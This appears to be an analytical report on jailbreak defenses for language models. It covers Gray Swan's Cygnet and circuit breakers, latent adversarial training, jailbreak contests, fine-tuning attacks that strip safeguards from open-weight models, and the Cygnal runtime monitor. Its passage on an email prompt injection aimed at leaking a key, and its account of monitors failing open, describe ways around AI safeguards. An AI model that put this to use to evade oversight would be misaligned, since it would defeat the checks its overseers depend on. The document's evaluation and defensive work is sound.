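Zou and colleagues tested Cygnet under the same ten conditions as the rerouted models. Its attack success rate was 0.0% in nine of them, including the plain request with no attack. The attack on input vectors, which optimizes the numbers entering the model's first layer instead of words, succeeded 7.9% of the time.

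The paper describes this as a reduction of "roughly two orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 100, in harmful output under strong attacks. The average over the ten conditions fell from 38.1% for Llama-3 to 0.8% for Cygnet, which is a factor of about 48, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The description is accurate if 1.7 is rounded to 2, but a reader who takes it to mean "a hundred times safer" would overestimate the reduction by a factor of about two.

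The published technique also accounts for only part of the improvement. Rerouting alone cut the average tenfold, from 38.1% to 3.8%. If Cygnet's circuit breakers resemble the published technique, the further drop to 0.8%, nearly fivefold, came from whatever Gray Swan added.

The factor of 48 depends on a single result, Cygnet's 7.9% under the attack on input vectors. Its rate in the other nine conditions was zero, so its average is 7.9% divided by ten. Without that attack, Llama-3's average would be 33.4% and Cygnet's would be zero, so the ratio would be undefined. Under the input-vector attack alone, the rate fell about tenfold, from 80.4% for Llama-3 to 7.9% for Cygnet, but rerouted Llama-3 had already reached 9.6%. Gray Swan's extra methods therefore lowered the rate by less than two percentage points on the one attack that still worked, and that difference could be chance. The rate for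 the attack that alters internal representations fell further, from 8.7% after rerouting to 0.0% for Cygnet. Perhaps training with representation control prepares a model for attacks that use the same kind of intervention, but the paper does not test this.

A score of 0.0% also needs an error bar. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of test items. At p = 0 the formula gives an error of zero, as if failure were impossible. They recommend other intervals, which still have a nonzero width at p = 0. Even if a condition used all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviors, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. With 100 trials the limit would be 3%. The nine zeros are not nine independent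 tests, because the researchers drew the requests for all nine from the same pool.

A customer who reached Cygnet only through a text interface could ignore the 7.9%, since nobody can alter input vectors by typing. In the seven text-only conditions, Cygnet averaged zero and the rerouted model averaged 2.4%. The 7.9% would matter more to an organization that ran Cygnet on its own hardware, because anyone who obtained the parameters from its servers could run the stronger attack on input vectors.

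### What the scores leave out

The paper doesn't report how often Cygnet refused harmless requests. The table of refusals on ordinary ChatGPT conversations omits Cygnet, as does the comparison between rerouting and activation probes. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because rerouting alone nearly tripled Llama-3's refusals, and a model that blocks attacks more completely might easily refuse more.

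The capability scores only rule out a model that refuses indiscriminately, which would fail the mathematics test. A model could decline every question about drugs, explosives or computer intrusion and still score 81.0 on grade-school mathematics. On its product page, Gray Swan describes results for capability, safety under attack and the moderation endpoint, but it mentions false positives only for the endpoint.

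In the launch announcement, Gray Swan also claimed that its research showed Cygnet to be significantly more resilient to powerful attacks than "existing state-of-the-art LLMs". The paper could not support this claim, because its table of attacks compares Cygnet only with small open models. Claude 3 Opus appears in the refusal table and GPT-4 Turbo served as a judge, but the researchers attacked neither. The claim may well have been true, since published attacks worked on many large commercial models at the time. Showing this required attacking Cygnet and its larger competitors under the same conditions, and in September Gray Swan organized a contest that came close to doing so.

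### The September 2024 contest

Gray Swan called the event the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship and offered $40,000 in prizes. *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, an undated personal account by Croft, describes it from a competitor's side. Gray Swan entered 25 models, three of them versions of Cygnet, and hid their names, so contestants did not know which company had built the model they were attacking. Contestants tried to get each model to produce forbidden material on a few set topics, including illegal drugs, explosives, a dangerous bacterium and politically charged articles. They had to do it in a single prompt. In the opening sprint, the first person to break a model won a prize.

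The contest was meant to last 24 hours. According to Croft, nobody broke any of the three Cygnet models in that time, and Gray Swan extended the contest to a month in the hope that someone would. Croft eventually found prompts that worked reliably on almost all the other models, but never on Cygnet. Croft finished 31st among what the account describes as hundreds of contestants, with 1,900 points, while the leaders had 2,300.

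Croft was therefore a capable competitor with no obvious reason to flatter the organizer, apart from evident enjoyment of the event. However, this is one contestant's memory. The statement about the first 24 hours covers everyone, but the description of the following weeks is mostly about Croft's own attempts. "Untouchable" could mean that nobody succeeded or only that Croft didn't, so someone else may have broken a Cygnet model before the end of the month.

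### How much a string of failures proves

Suppose that every attempt on a model has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Medical statisticians call the result the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) gives the example of 300 patients with no adverse reactions, where the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The paper recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

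Applied to attacks on a model, the rule gives these limits:

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

The right-hand column is a worst case, because the true rate may be far below the limit. A more neutral calculation uses a method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After n failed attempts, the probability that the next n also all fail is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or nearly one half. A model that has survived a day of attacks therefore has only about an even chance of surviving the same number again, so a clean first day is a poor guide to the following month. Someone who began with more confidence in Cygnet would get a higher figure.

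These limits cannot be calculated for Cygnet because Croft does not say how many attempts contestants made on it. When a study reports zero cases of harm, Loke and colleagues suggest asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Of these, Croft reports only the equivalent length of time.

### Why contest attempts are not independent trials

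Even with a count of attempts, 3/n would be too optimistic, because a contestant whose idea fails will often try small variations on it, which are likely to fail for the same reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, where several questions may concern one passage of text. If the results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as a single observation. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error in real benchmark data.

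If each contestant makes m attempts, and the results of any two attempts by the same contestant have correlation ρ, then by Miller's formula n attempts count as about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 50 contestants made 20 attempts each and all 1,000 failed, the limit would be 0.3% if the attempts were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the attempts would count as about 95, and the limit would rise to 3.1%. With perfect correlation they would count as 50, and it would rise to 6%. Contestants also traded advice in a shared chat group, according to Croft, so attempts by different people were probably correlated too. When every attempt fails, an analyst has to guess the correlation, because identical results contain no information about which attempts would have succeeded together.

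The success rate also changes over time. Contestants learn from failures, so their later attempts should be better. But prizes for first breaks encourage people to spend the opening hours on whichever models seem weakest. A model that resists the first few prompts may then get few further attempts, which would make it look stronger than it is. Extending the contest to a month probably corrected this partly, since by then the unbroken models were the obvious targets.

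Contest attempts were also a narrow sample of what a public service receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. One reason is the number of attempts. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try. The paper proposes estimating how likely each failed prompt was to succeed, instead of recording only that it failed, so that near misses count as evidence. For Cygnet, Gray Swan was best placed to make such estimates. The other reason is that users may send kinds of input that the trial did not include. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that no forecast based on common inputs can predict failures on rare ones if the model's behavior on the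 two is largely unrelated.

The contest left out several kinds of input that matter for rerouting. Contestants could not use multi-turn conversations, which Zou and colleagues had also excluded from their claims. They could not alter input vectors, the only attack that had worked on Cygnet in the paper. The short list of topics was mostly of the kind that any developer of a hardened model would include in its training data, and the rerouting experiments had shown that protection can be much weaker for kinds of harm that the training data leaves out.

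### Filters, judges and the organizer's interest

Croft reports getting answers from many of the models, but says Gray Swan's automated guardrails redacted them before they could count as a win. Contestants were therefore attacking a model with an output filter behind it. The filter may have redacted harmless text by mistake, or it may have caught harmful text that the model had produced. Croft does not say whether this happened with Cygnet, so the absence of a recorded break does not establish that the three models never produced harmful text.

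Croft could not always get full instructions out of a model, which suggests that partial answers earned less or nothing. Such a strict standard would favor small models, since one with 8 billion parameters may get the details wrong even when it tries to comply. The contest, as Croft describes it, also favored models that refuse too much, because it did not penalize models for refusing harmless questions. A version of Cygnet that refused every mention of chemistry would have done perfectly, so the contest results cannot fill in the column missing from the paper's refusal table.

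Gray Swan had built three of the entrants, set the rules, chosen the topics and run the filter. It was also selling Cygnet, and an unbroken record was good advertising. It knew the topics before the contestants did and could have trained Cygnet on them, though nothing in Croft's account suggests that it did. Hiding the models' names was a sensible safeguard because it kept contestants from going easy on Cygnet or singling it out, but an outside organizer with no model in the contest would have removed the doubt.

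The comparison with the other 22 models is better evidence than Cygnet's record of zero breaks alone. The single-prompt rule made all 25 models harder to break, and so did the filter if Gray Swan applied it evenly. Under the same rules, the same contestants broke other companies' models but did not break Cygnet in the first 24 hours. Weak attackers or strict judges can't easily explain that difference. Over-refusal could explain it. A small model's lack of expertise could too, but the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the same size and often complied under attack, so small size alone does not make a model safe by HarmBench's standard.

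Cygnet was therefore probably unusually hard to break with a single prompt in September 2024. Its undisclosed training may have contributed as much to this as its circuit breakers did, and the contest could not separate the two effects because it tested models only through their inputs and outputs. To separate them, researchers needed models whose parameters they could inspect and whose training they could repeat with one component removed.

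## Latent adversarial training and outside tests of open models, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Cygnet, several defended models have public parameters, so researchers can examine their internals. Some use rerouting, and others use latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well despite disturbances to its activations.

LAT began in image recognition. In March 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied it to both language and image models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, targeting failures that a developer has not yet discovered. Ordinary adversarial training needs inputs that make the model fail, and nobody can search all possible inputs. Casper and colleagues hypothesized that some failures are easier to trigger by changing activations than by choosing words, because activations represent concepts more compactly. They did not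 assume that a real attacker could reach the activations, but used changes to them during training to stand in for attacks that nobody has thought of.

### The inner and outer steps

LAT solves this problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ the output the developer wants. The function f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and θ stands for the parameters of both. The perturbation δᵢ is a vector added to the activations, ε limits its length, and L is the loss, which is high when the desired output is unlikely.

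In the inner step, the training code holds the parameters fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. It takes several small steps that increase the loss and shortens the perturbation whenever its length exceeds the limit. In the outer step, the code holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

Suppose a tiny model represents a harmful request as (1, 0.5). It multiplies these numbers by the weights (3, 4) and adds the results to get a refusal score of 5. The logistic function converts this score into a 99.3% probability of refusing. With ε = 1, the worst perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which points directly against the weights. It changes the representation to (0.4, −0.3), which lowers the score to 0 and the probability of refusing to 50%.

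One outer step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (3.2, 3.85). The model now relies more on the first number, which stayed positive under attack, and less on the second, which changed sign. Even if the attacker finds a new worst perturbation, the model refuses with a probability of 53%. Training repeats the two steps many times over many examples.

Casper and colleagues had their clearest success with images. They tested an image classifier against 18 kinds of attack not used in its training and measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. LAT improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. In a similar test on text classification, the advantage was only 1.1%. In some settings, either kind of training made a language model more responsive to a trojan, a hidden trigger they had planted in it.

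### Training against specific harmful answers

The 2024 method pushes the model away from good behavior in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the perturbation more specific. In their targeted version, each training example has a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer ỹᵢ, and the inner step looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

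min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

The perturbation affects only the request's tokens. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues applied it at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each. The outer step then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. To preserve Llama-3's general ability, they also penalized changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations.

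The table compares the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that had further refusal training and one that also had adversarial training. The results for the two retrained versions are averages over three training runs.

| | Original | Further refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
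| Attack success: plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated prompts (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of the six attack success rates | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

Further refusal training accounts for most of the improvement. Adversarial training then reduced the remaining successful attacks by about two-thirds and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. That reduction can't be attributed to LAT alone, because the third version also trained on perturbed input vectors, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the two kinds of perturbation separately on Llama-3. They did so on Llama-2-7B-chat, where adding LAT gave the best average robustness. Compliance with harmless requests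 also rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These attack success rates are not comparable with those from June 2024, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a different automated judge. They estimated that in some cases most of the successful attacks the judge counted were false alarms, so the true rates may be lower. But they found hand-written prompts that got past the defended Llama-3.

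LAT takes much less computation than the adversarial training behind R2D2, the model that Zou and colleagues used for comparison. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT to Llama-2, it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer hours of processor time than R2D2's method.

They also warn that LAT is hard to tune, and that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size matters a great deal. Later users have chosen quite different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a LAT baseline that limits the perturbation to a length of 6.0 and takes 16 inner steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2.0 and 8 steps, though on other models and for a different purpose, preventing leaks of private information. We therefore learn little about how strong the training was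 from knowing only that a developer used LAT.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation or data the method needs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) replaces full retraining with small low-rank updates. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm, whereas earlier LAT work on refusals used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones.

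### How LAT differs from rerouting

Rerouting trains a model to keep harmful activations from pointing in certain directions, without specifying what the model should answer. LAT instead trains the model to refuse a harmful request even when something disturbs its internal representation of that request, and doesn't constrain how the model represents it. When LAT works, the user gets an ordinary refusal instead of gibberish.

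Rerouting depends on harmful answers producing similar internal states whatever the prompt, while LAT depends on the perturbations in training resembling what real jailbreaks do to the activations. A jailbreak may still succeed against LAT if it moves the activations farther than ε, or in a way that the inner step never finds.

Rerouting is simpler to run because LAT has to search for a new perturbation at every training step. The adversarial training in the table took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, though each adversarial run finished within 12 hours on one GPU.

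*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined rerouting with latent perturbations, applying both at the same six layers. The work came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The combination performed about as well overall as rerouting alone, but tended to resist some text attacks better.

### Models that anyone can download

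Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested ready-made models from both research lines and released 64 of their own. With the models from *Deep Ignorance*, these make up the main documented releases:

| Model | Defense | Released by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR | Rerouting | Gray Swan | Research checkpoint for the June 2024 paper |
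| robust-llama3-8b-instruct | Targeted LAT, with perturbed input vectors | Sheshadri and colleagues | Research, with a public chat demonstration |
| 16 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Rerouting (8), RMU with LAT (8) | Che and colleagues | Research on whether unlearning survives attack |
| Six models with 6.9 billion parameters | Rerouting (3), rerouting with LAT (3) | O'Brien and colleagues | Research on safeguards for open-weight models |

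All of these accompany research papers. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their chat page as a demonstration of one technique and "not a product". The models from *Deep Ignorance* lack the instruction training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and O'Brien and colleagues say these models are less capable than existing open models of similar size.

The releases are most useful for comparison, because they let outsiders separate the effects of the components. Sheshadri and colleagues also released a control model that had refusal training without LAT. O'Brien and colleagues released their undefended base model, along with versions whose original training data left out text on dangerous biology.

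### Capability, over-refusal and longer conversations

The most detailed outside measurements come from Che and colleagues. They used both methods for unlearning, to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. Each method trained on 1,600 passages of hazardous text and up to 1,600 passages of ordinary text. The researchers combined safety and capability into one score:

Score = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − 0.25)

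W is the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, and U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. The subscript 0 marks the original model. A score of 1 means that accuracy on these hazardous-knowledge questions fell to the level of guessing with no loss of general ability.

| | Original | Rerouting | RMU | RMU with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, no attack | 70% | 26% | 26% | 32% |
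| Hazardous biology, best text attack | 75% | 28% | 34% | 39% |
| Hazardous biology, best tampering attack | 71% | 66% | 57% | 64% |
| MMLU | 64% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| AGIEval (standardized exams) | 41% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Score | 0 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Rerouting scored highest of the eight methods that Che and colleagues compared. None of these researchers built the method, so the result is good support for the original claim that it reduces general ability only slightly. It also resisted text attacks well, with the strongest of five recovering only two points. The model's MMLU score fell by three points, but MMLU includes questions on biology and virology, so some of that loss may be the intended unlearning.

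Sheshadri and colleagues reported that adding LAT to RMU removed more hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Llama-3, however, retained more hazardous knowledge after RMU with LAT than after RMU alone, both with and without attacks. Casper co-wrote the papers behind both results, so the less favorable one didn't come from a rival group. The figures for each method come from a single training run, and different settings might have reversed the order. Still, a benefit from LAT in one model doesn't guarantee a benefit in another.

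Unlike those two comparisons, *X-Boundary* (2025) measures over-refusal, and it also tests longer conversations. It proposes a competing defense for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compares it with circuit breakers under ActorAttack, an automated attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. The two defenses tied for the lowest attack success rate, but the competing defense had an average over-refusal rate 20.05% lower. The paper attributes this difference to the way other defenses can mistake harmless requests for harmful ones when their representations are close.

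If the 20.05% is a difference in percentage points, circuit breakers refused at least a fifth of the harmless test requests on average. Zou and colleagues had found a refusal rate of 6.2% on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where borderline requests are presumably rarer. The researchers behind a competing defense stood to benefit from this result, and nobody independent of both sides seems to have replicated it.

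The tie under ActorAttack suggests that circuit breakers keep some of their protection over several turns. Human attackers are a harder test, and Nathaniel Li and other researchers concluded in August 2024, in work that Che and colleagues cite, that language model defenses did not yet withstand people who attacked over several turns.

### Resistance to further fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a small amount of training can undo these defenses. Sheshadri and colleagues reported this weakness in their own method. They took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking knowledge and trained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. This closed 74.7% of the gap in test accuracy between the altered and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it.

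Che and colleagues allowed up to 16 training steps on at most 128 examples, whereas the June 2024 recipe takes 150 steps to install rerouting. Such brief training could restore more than 30 points on the biology questions for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored over 25 points. Under the most effective tampering attack, the rerouted model regained 40 of the 44 points it had lost.

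TAR (tamper attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it, held up better. The model's accuracy rose only to 36% under the best tampering attack. But its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, so it could barely hold a conversation.

These figures concern hazardous knowledge, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might behave differently. Che and colleagues therefore also attacked nine ready-made versions of Llama-3, including Gray Swan's rerouted model and Sheshadri and colleagues' model. All the safety-trained versions were vulnerable to tampering.

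Someone can remove a defense without intending to. O'Brien and colleagues trained their rerouted models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to imitate a company adapting a model to its own documents. Rerouting quickly became ineffective, with or without LAT. Models originally trained without the hazardous text did not acquire the hazardous knowledge this way. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, over ten times as much as the best defenses added after training withstood.

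This is strong evidence that rerouting mostly blocks access to knowledge that remains in the parameters. Filtering has a different weakness: a model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put the passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well unless they also had rerouting, so rerouting added protection. When they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the passages, every defense failed.

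*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing such defenses, finds that current defenses added during safety training mostly fail under systematic tampering. It also cites earlier work showing that developers often claim resistance to thousands of steps or more, but the best defenses last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

These findings weaken any suggestion that rerouting makes an open-weight model safe to release, because an attacker who can run the model can usually also train it for 16 steps. They don't contradict the June 2024 results, since none of the ten conditions in that paper involved retraining the model. Gray Swan and the rerouting researchers do not appear to have replied publicly to the findings.

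Fine-tuning tests can also help a company that keeps its parameters secret. Che and colleagues attacked 65 altered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best text attack. Against a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, this held for 60 of the 65. A company could therefore fine-tune a model before release to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract. The pattern may not hold for larger models or other model families, which the study did not test.

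## 2025 to 2026: Gray Swan turns from a hardened model to a runtime monitor

By June 2026, the web address where Gray Swan had sold Cygnet led to a page about a different product, Cygnal. Cygnal is a runtime monitor, which checks what goes into and out of a language model and can block whatever breaks the customer's rules. The page, titled *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, mentions neither Cygnet nor circuit breakers.

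On May 28, 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced a $40 million funding round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. In the announcement, the company named Cygnal; Shade, the testing tool that had launched alongside Cygnet; and Arena, the platform for its attack contests. It did not mention Cygnet. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of an English article, the round valued Gray Swan at $200 million, and most of the company's revenue came from leading AI labs.

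Gray Swan's product pages, documentation and funding announcement give no date or reason for the change, and its *Latest News* has no item on Cygnet's withdrawal or Cygnal's launch. An announcement may exist elsewhere. Some organizations may still run Cygnet, since the company had offered it for use on customers' own hardware.

Cygnal may have grown out of the moderation endpoint that Gray Swan sold alongside Cygnet, which would mean the company dropped the model but kept the filter. Gray Swan's *Monitor Requests*, which seems to be an older guide, explains how customers can adjust Cygnal's "moderation behavior".

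### What Cygnal checks

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and co-author of the rerouting paper, described Cygnal in June 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. He called it a "filter model" that sits between the user and the main model, and between the main model and its tools. It is small compared with the models it guards. Customers write policies in ordinary language, and Cygnal checks whether a message or action violates them. *Gray Swan integration with TrueFoundry* (Dutta Gupta, 2026) quotes a sample rule that forbids specific financial recommendations. A customer who supplies no policy gets a default one for content safety.

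Suppose a company's agent reads incoming email and can send replies. One email contains hidden text telling the agent to send a secret key to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that reaches the model through material it retrieves rather than the user's request. Gray Swan's *How Cygnal Works* recommends checks that give Cygnal several chances to stop it. The company's software first sends Cygnal the user's request, which looks harmless, and then the email, where Cygnal can flag the injection. If the agent follows the hidden text anyway, Cygnal can flag the outgoing message before the agent sends it.

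Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, explained on the podcast why the last of these checks matters most. A customer may not want a coding agent to abandon three hours of work because it came across an injection, but actions that violate the policy do need to be stopped.

Cygnal returns a score from 0 to 1 and lists the rules it flags as broken. The customer's software compares the score with a threshold, then blocks the exchange, replaces the answer with a warning or only records the violation. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests to various companies' models, and its setup guide, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, suggests a threshold of 0.5. By default, if Cygnal fails or takes longer than 30 seconds, the request goes ahead unchecked. An outage at Gray Swan therefore doesn't stop the customer's service, but it leaves the model unmonitored until Cygnal recovers.

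The checks also take time. In July 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced a connection to TrueFoundry, another program that routes requests, and said screening an incoming request takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. As Dutta Gupta explains, TrueFoundry sends a prompt to Cygnal and the main model at the same time. The check usually finishes first, so the user doesn't notice it. Checks on answers can't overlap like this, because the answer has to exist before Cygnal can read it. If an agent made 50 tool calls, and each call and each result took 150 milliseconds to check, the checks would add 15 seconds to the task.

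False alarms add up too. If each of those 100 checks had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly blocking the agent, about 9.5% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) would be interrupted at least once. So a monitor with a very low over-refusal rate per message could still be annoying to use with an agent. TrueFoundry's customers can start in a mode that only records violations, so they can measure false alarms on their own traffic before blocking anything.

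### Does Cygnal use activations?

When Cygnal is used through LiteLLM, it cannot read the internal states of the model it guards, and Gray Swan does not claim that it does. Gray Swan's reference guide, *Cygnal Monitor*, describes a service that checks "the provided text". LiteLLM sends Cygnal the conversation, the model's answer, any tool calls and the definitions of the available tools, but no activations. In LiteLLM's examples, the guarded models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ordinary interfaces don't give customers activations to pass on.

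Cygnal is itself a language model, so it could still use its own activations. Gray Swan could have attached a probe to it, or hardened it with rerouting so that attackers can't easily fool it. The public documentation doesn't rule out either possibility. But when the podcast's host asked about approaches that Gray Swan was not yet taking, Kolter pointed to research that might identify the "activation patterns" behind unwanted behavior. He probably wouldn't have called this a future direction if Cygnal already depended on it.

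### Why a monitor may be easier to sell

The two approaches place very different demands on a customer:

| | Representation rerouting | Cygnal |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | The model's parameters | The messages and tool calls |
| When the customer changes models | Repeat the training and testing | Send the new model's traffic to the monitor |
| Who decides what to block | Whoever builds the training data | The customer, in written rules |
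| Extra computation per request | None | One or more checks |
| If someone copies the model | The defense stays until further training removes it | The copy has no monitor |

Access to a model's parameters is a bigger obstacle than training time, which was only 20 minutes for Llama-3-8B. A business that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot retrain it with Gray Swan's loss function. In 2024 the business would have had to replace its model with Cygnet, which had only 8 billion parameters. It can now add Cygnal and keep the model it has.

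Rerouting is also poorly suited to rules that differ between customers, because Zou and colleagues intended it for content that a model should never produce. In one scenario from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, an agent sold insulin under a rule that capped the price at $35 a vial, and contestants tried to make it charge $350. An instruction to sell a drug for $350 is wrong only because of the rule, so rerouting has no distinctive harmful state to disrupt. A monitor given the rule can check the price against the cap. On the podcast, Kolter described business-specific policies as among the clearest reasons to adopt Cygnal.

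These advantages probably explain much of the change, but this is inferred from the two products, and the company has not given it as a reason. Cygnet may simply have sold badly, or customers may have wanted help with agents before Gray Swan could reroute a model capable enough to run them. Evidence that brief fine-tuning undoes rerouting is less likely to have prompted the change, because it matters most for open-weight models, which a monitor protects even less.

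Gray Swan has kept circuit breakers as a research subject. Its *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* includes them among the company's achievements. In slides for an October 2025 lecture at Stanford, Andy Zou, the first author of the rerouting paper, still listed "generalized circuit breaking" as a goal, so he evidently regarded the broader problem as unsolved.

### The 2025 agent contest

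From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The contest had 44 scenarios, almost 2,000 participants and $171,800 in prizes. Unlike the 2024 contest, this one had outside judges. The UK AI Security Institute ruled on appeals, and its US counterpart was a co-judge.

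The published results for individual models allow a check on the totals. In its summary, Gray Swan (2025) gives the number of chats and successful attacks for all 22. The table shows some of them, with the sums for the whole contest:

| Model | Successful attacks | Chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
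| Command R | 3,833 | 103,121 | 3.72% |
| Grok 2 | 3,470 | 83,715 | 4.15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |
| All 22 models | 62,137 | 1,797,957 | 3.46% |

The sums agree with the company's rounded figures of 62,000 and 1.8 million. The share of attempts that succeeded was 3.46%, or about one in 29. However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* repeated. This cannot be an average of the 22 rates, even a weighted one, because the highest is 6.49%. The researchers may have averaged over scenarios, giving each the same weight regardless of its number of attempts.

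On the same basis as the 12.7% figure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. A filter that reads only the user's prompt would miss the indirect injections, which is a good argument for checking tool results, as Cygnal does.

Determined attackers also succeeded despite low success rates per attempt. Contestants broke every model in every scenario at least once, and the top five tied at 924 "unique breaks" each. If a unique break means one scenario on one model, the 22 models and 44 scenarios allowed 968 breaks, and each of the five found about 95% of them. The tie suggests that 924 may have been the maximum, which would fit if one model did not count toward the ranking, since 21 × 44 is 924. Either way, a skilled person with a month could break the models in nearly every scenario.

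The automated judges counted some of the 62,137 successes by mistake. In a scenario that forbade the agent to use French, for example, one contestant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted this as French. The researchers found several such errors by hand but didn't estimate how common they were. The errors would need to be very common to change the main result, since the average combination of model and scenario had 64 recorded breaks.

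No model known to use rerouting took part. The researchers list OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral as the developers. Gray Swan, which had entered three versions of Cygnet in 2024, isn't among them. It named 15 of the 22 models and kept seven anonymous at the labs' request. None of the 15 comes from Google or Amazon, so the other seven presumably include at least one model from each. Any of the eight developers could have used rerouting without disclosing it.

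The contest therefore provides no evidence on whether rerouting protects agents. The closest evidence is still the function-calling test in the June 2024 paper. The contest didn't test Cygnal either. Zou, Lin and colleagues found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that agents need additional defenses. Their finding supports adding some protection, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would have stopped the 62,137 attacks. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, has a commercial interest in that question because it sells a monitor.

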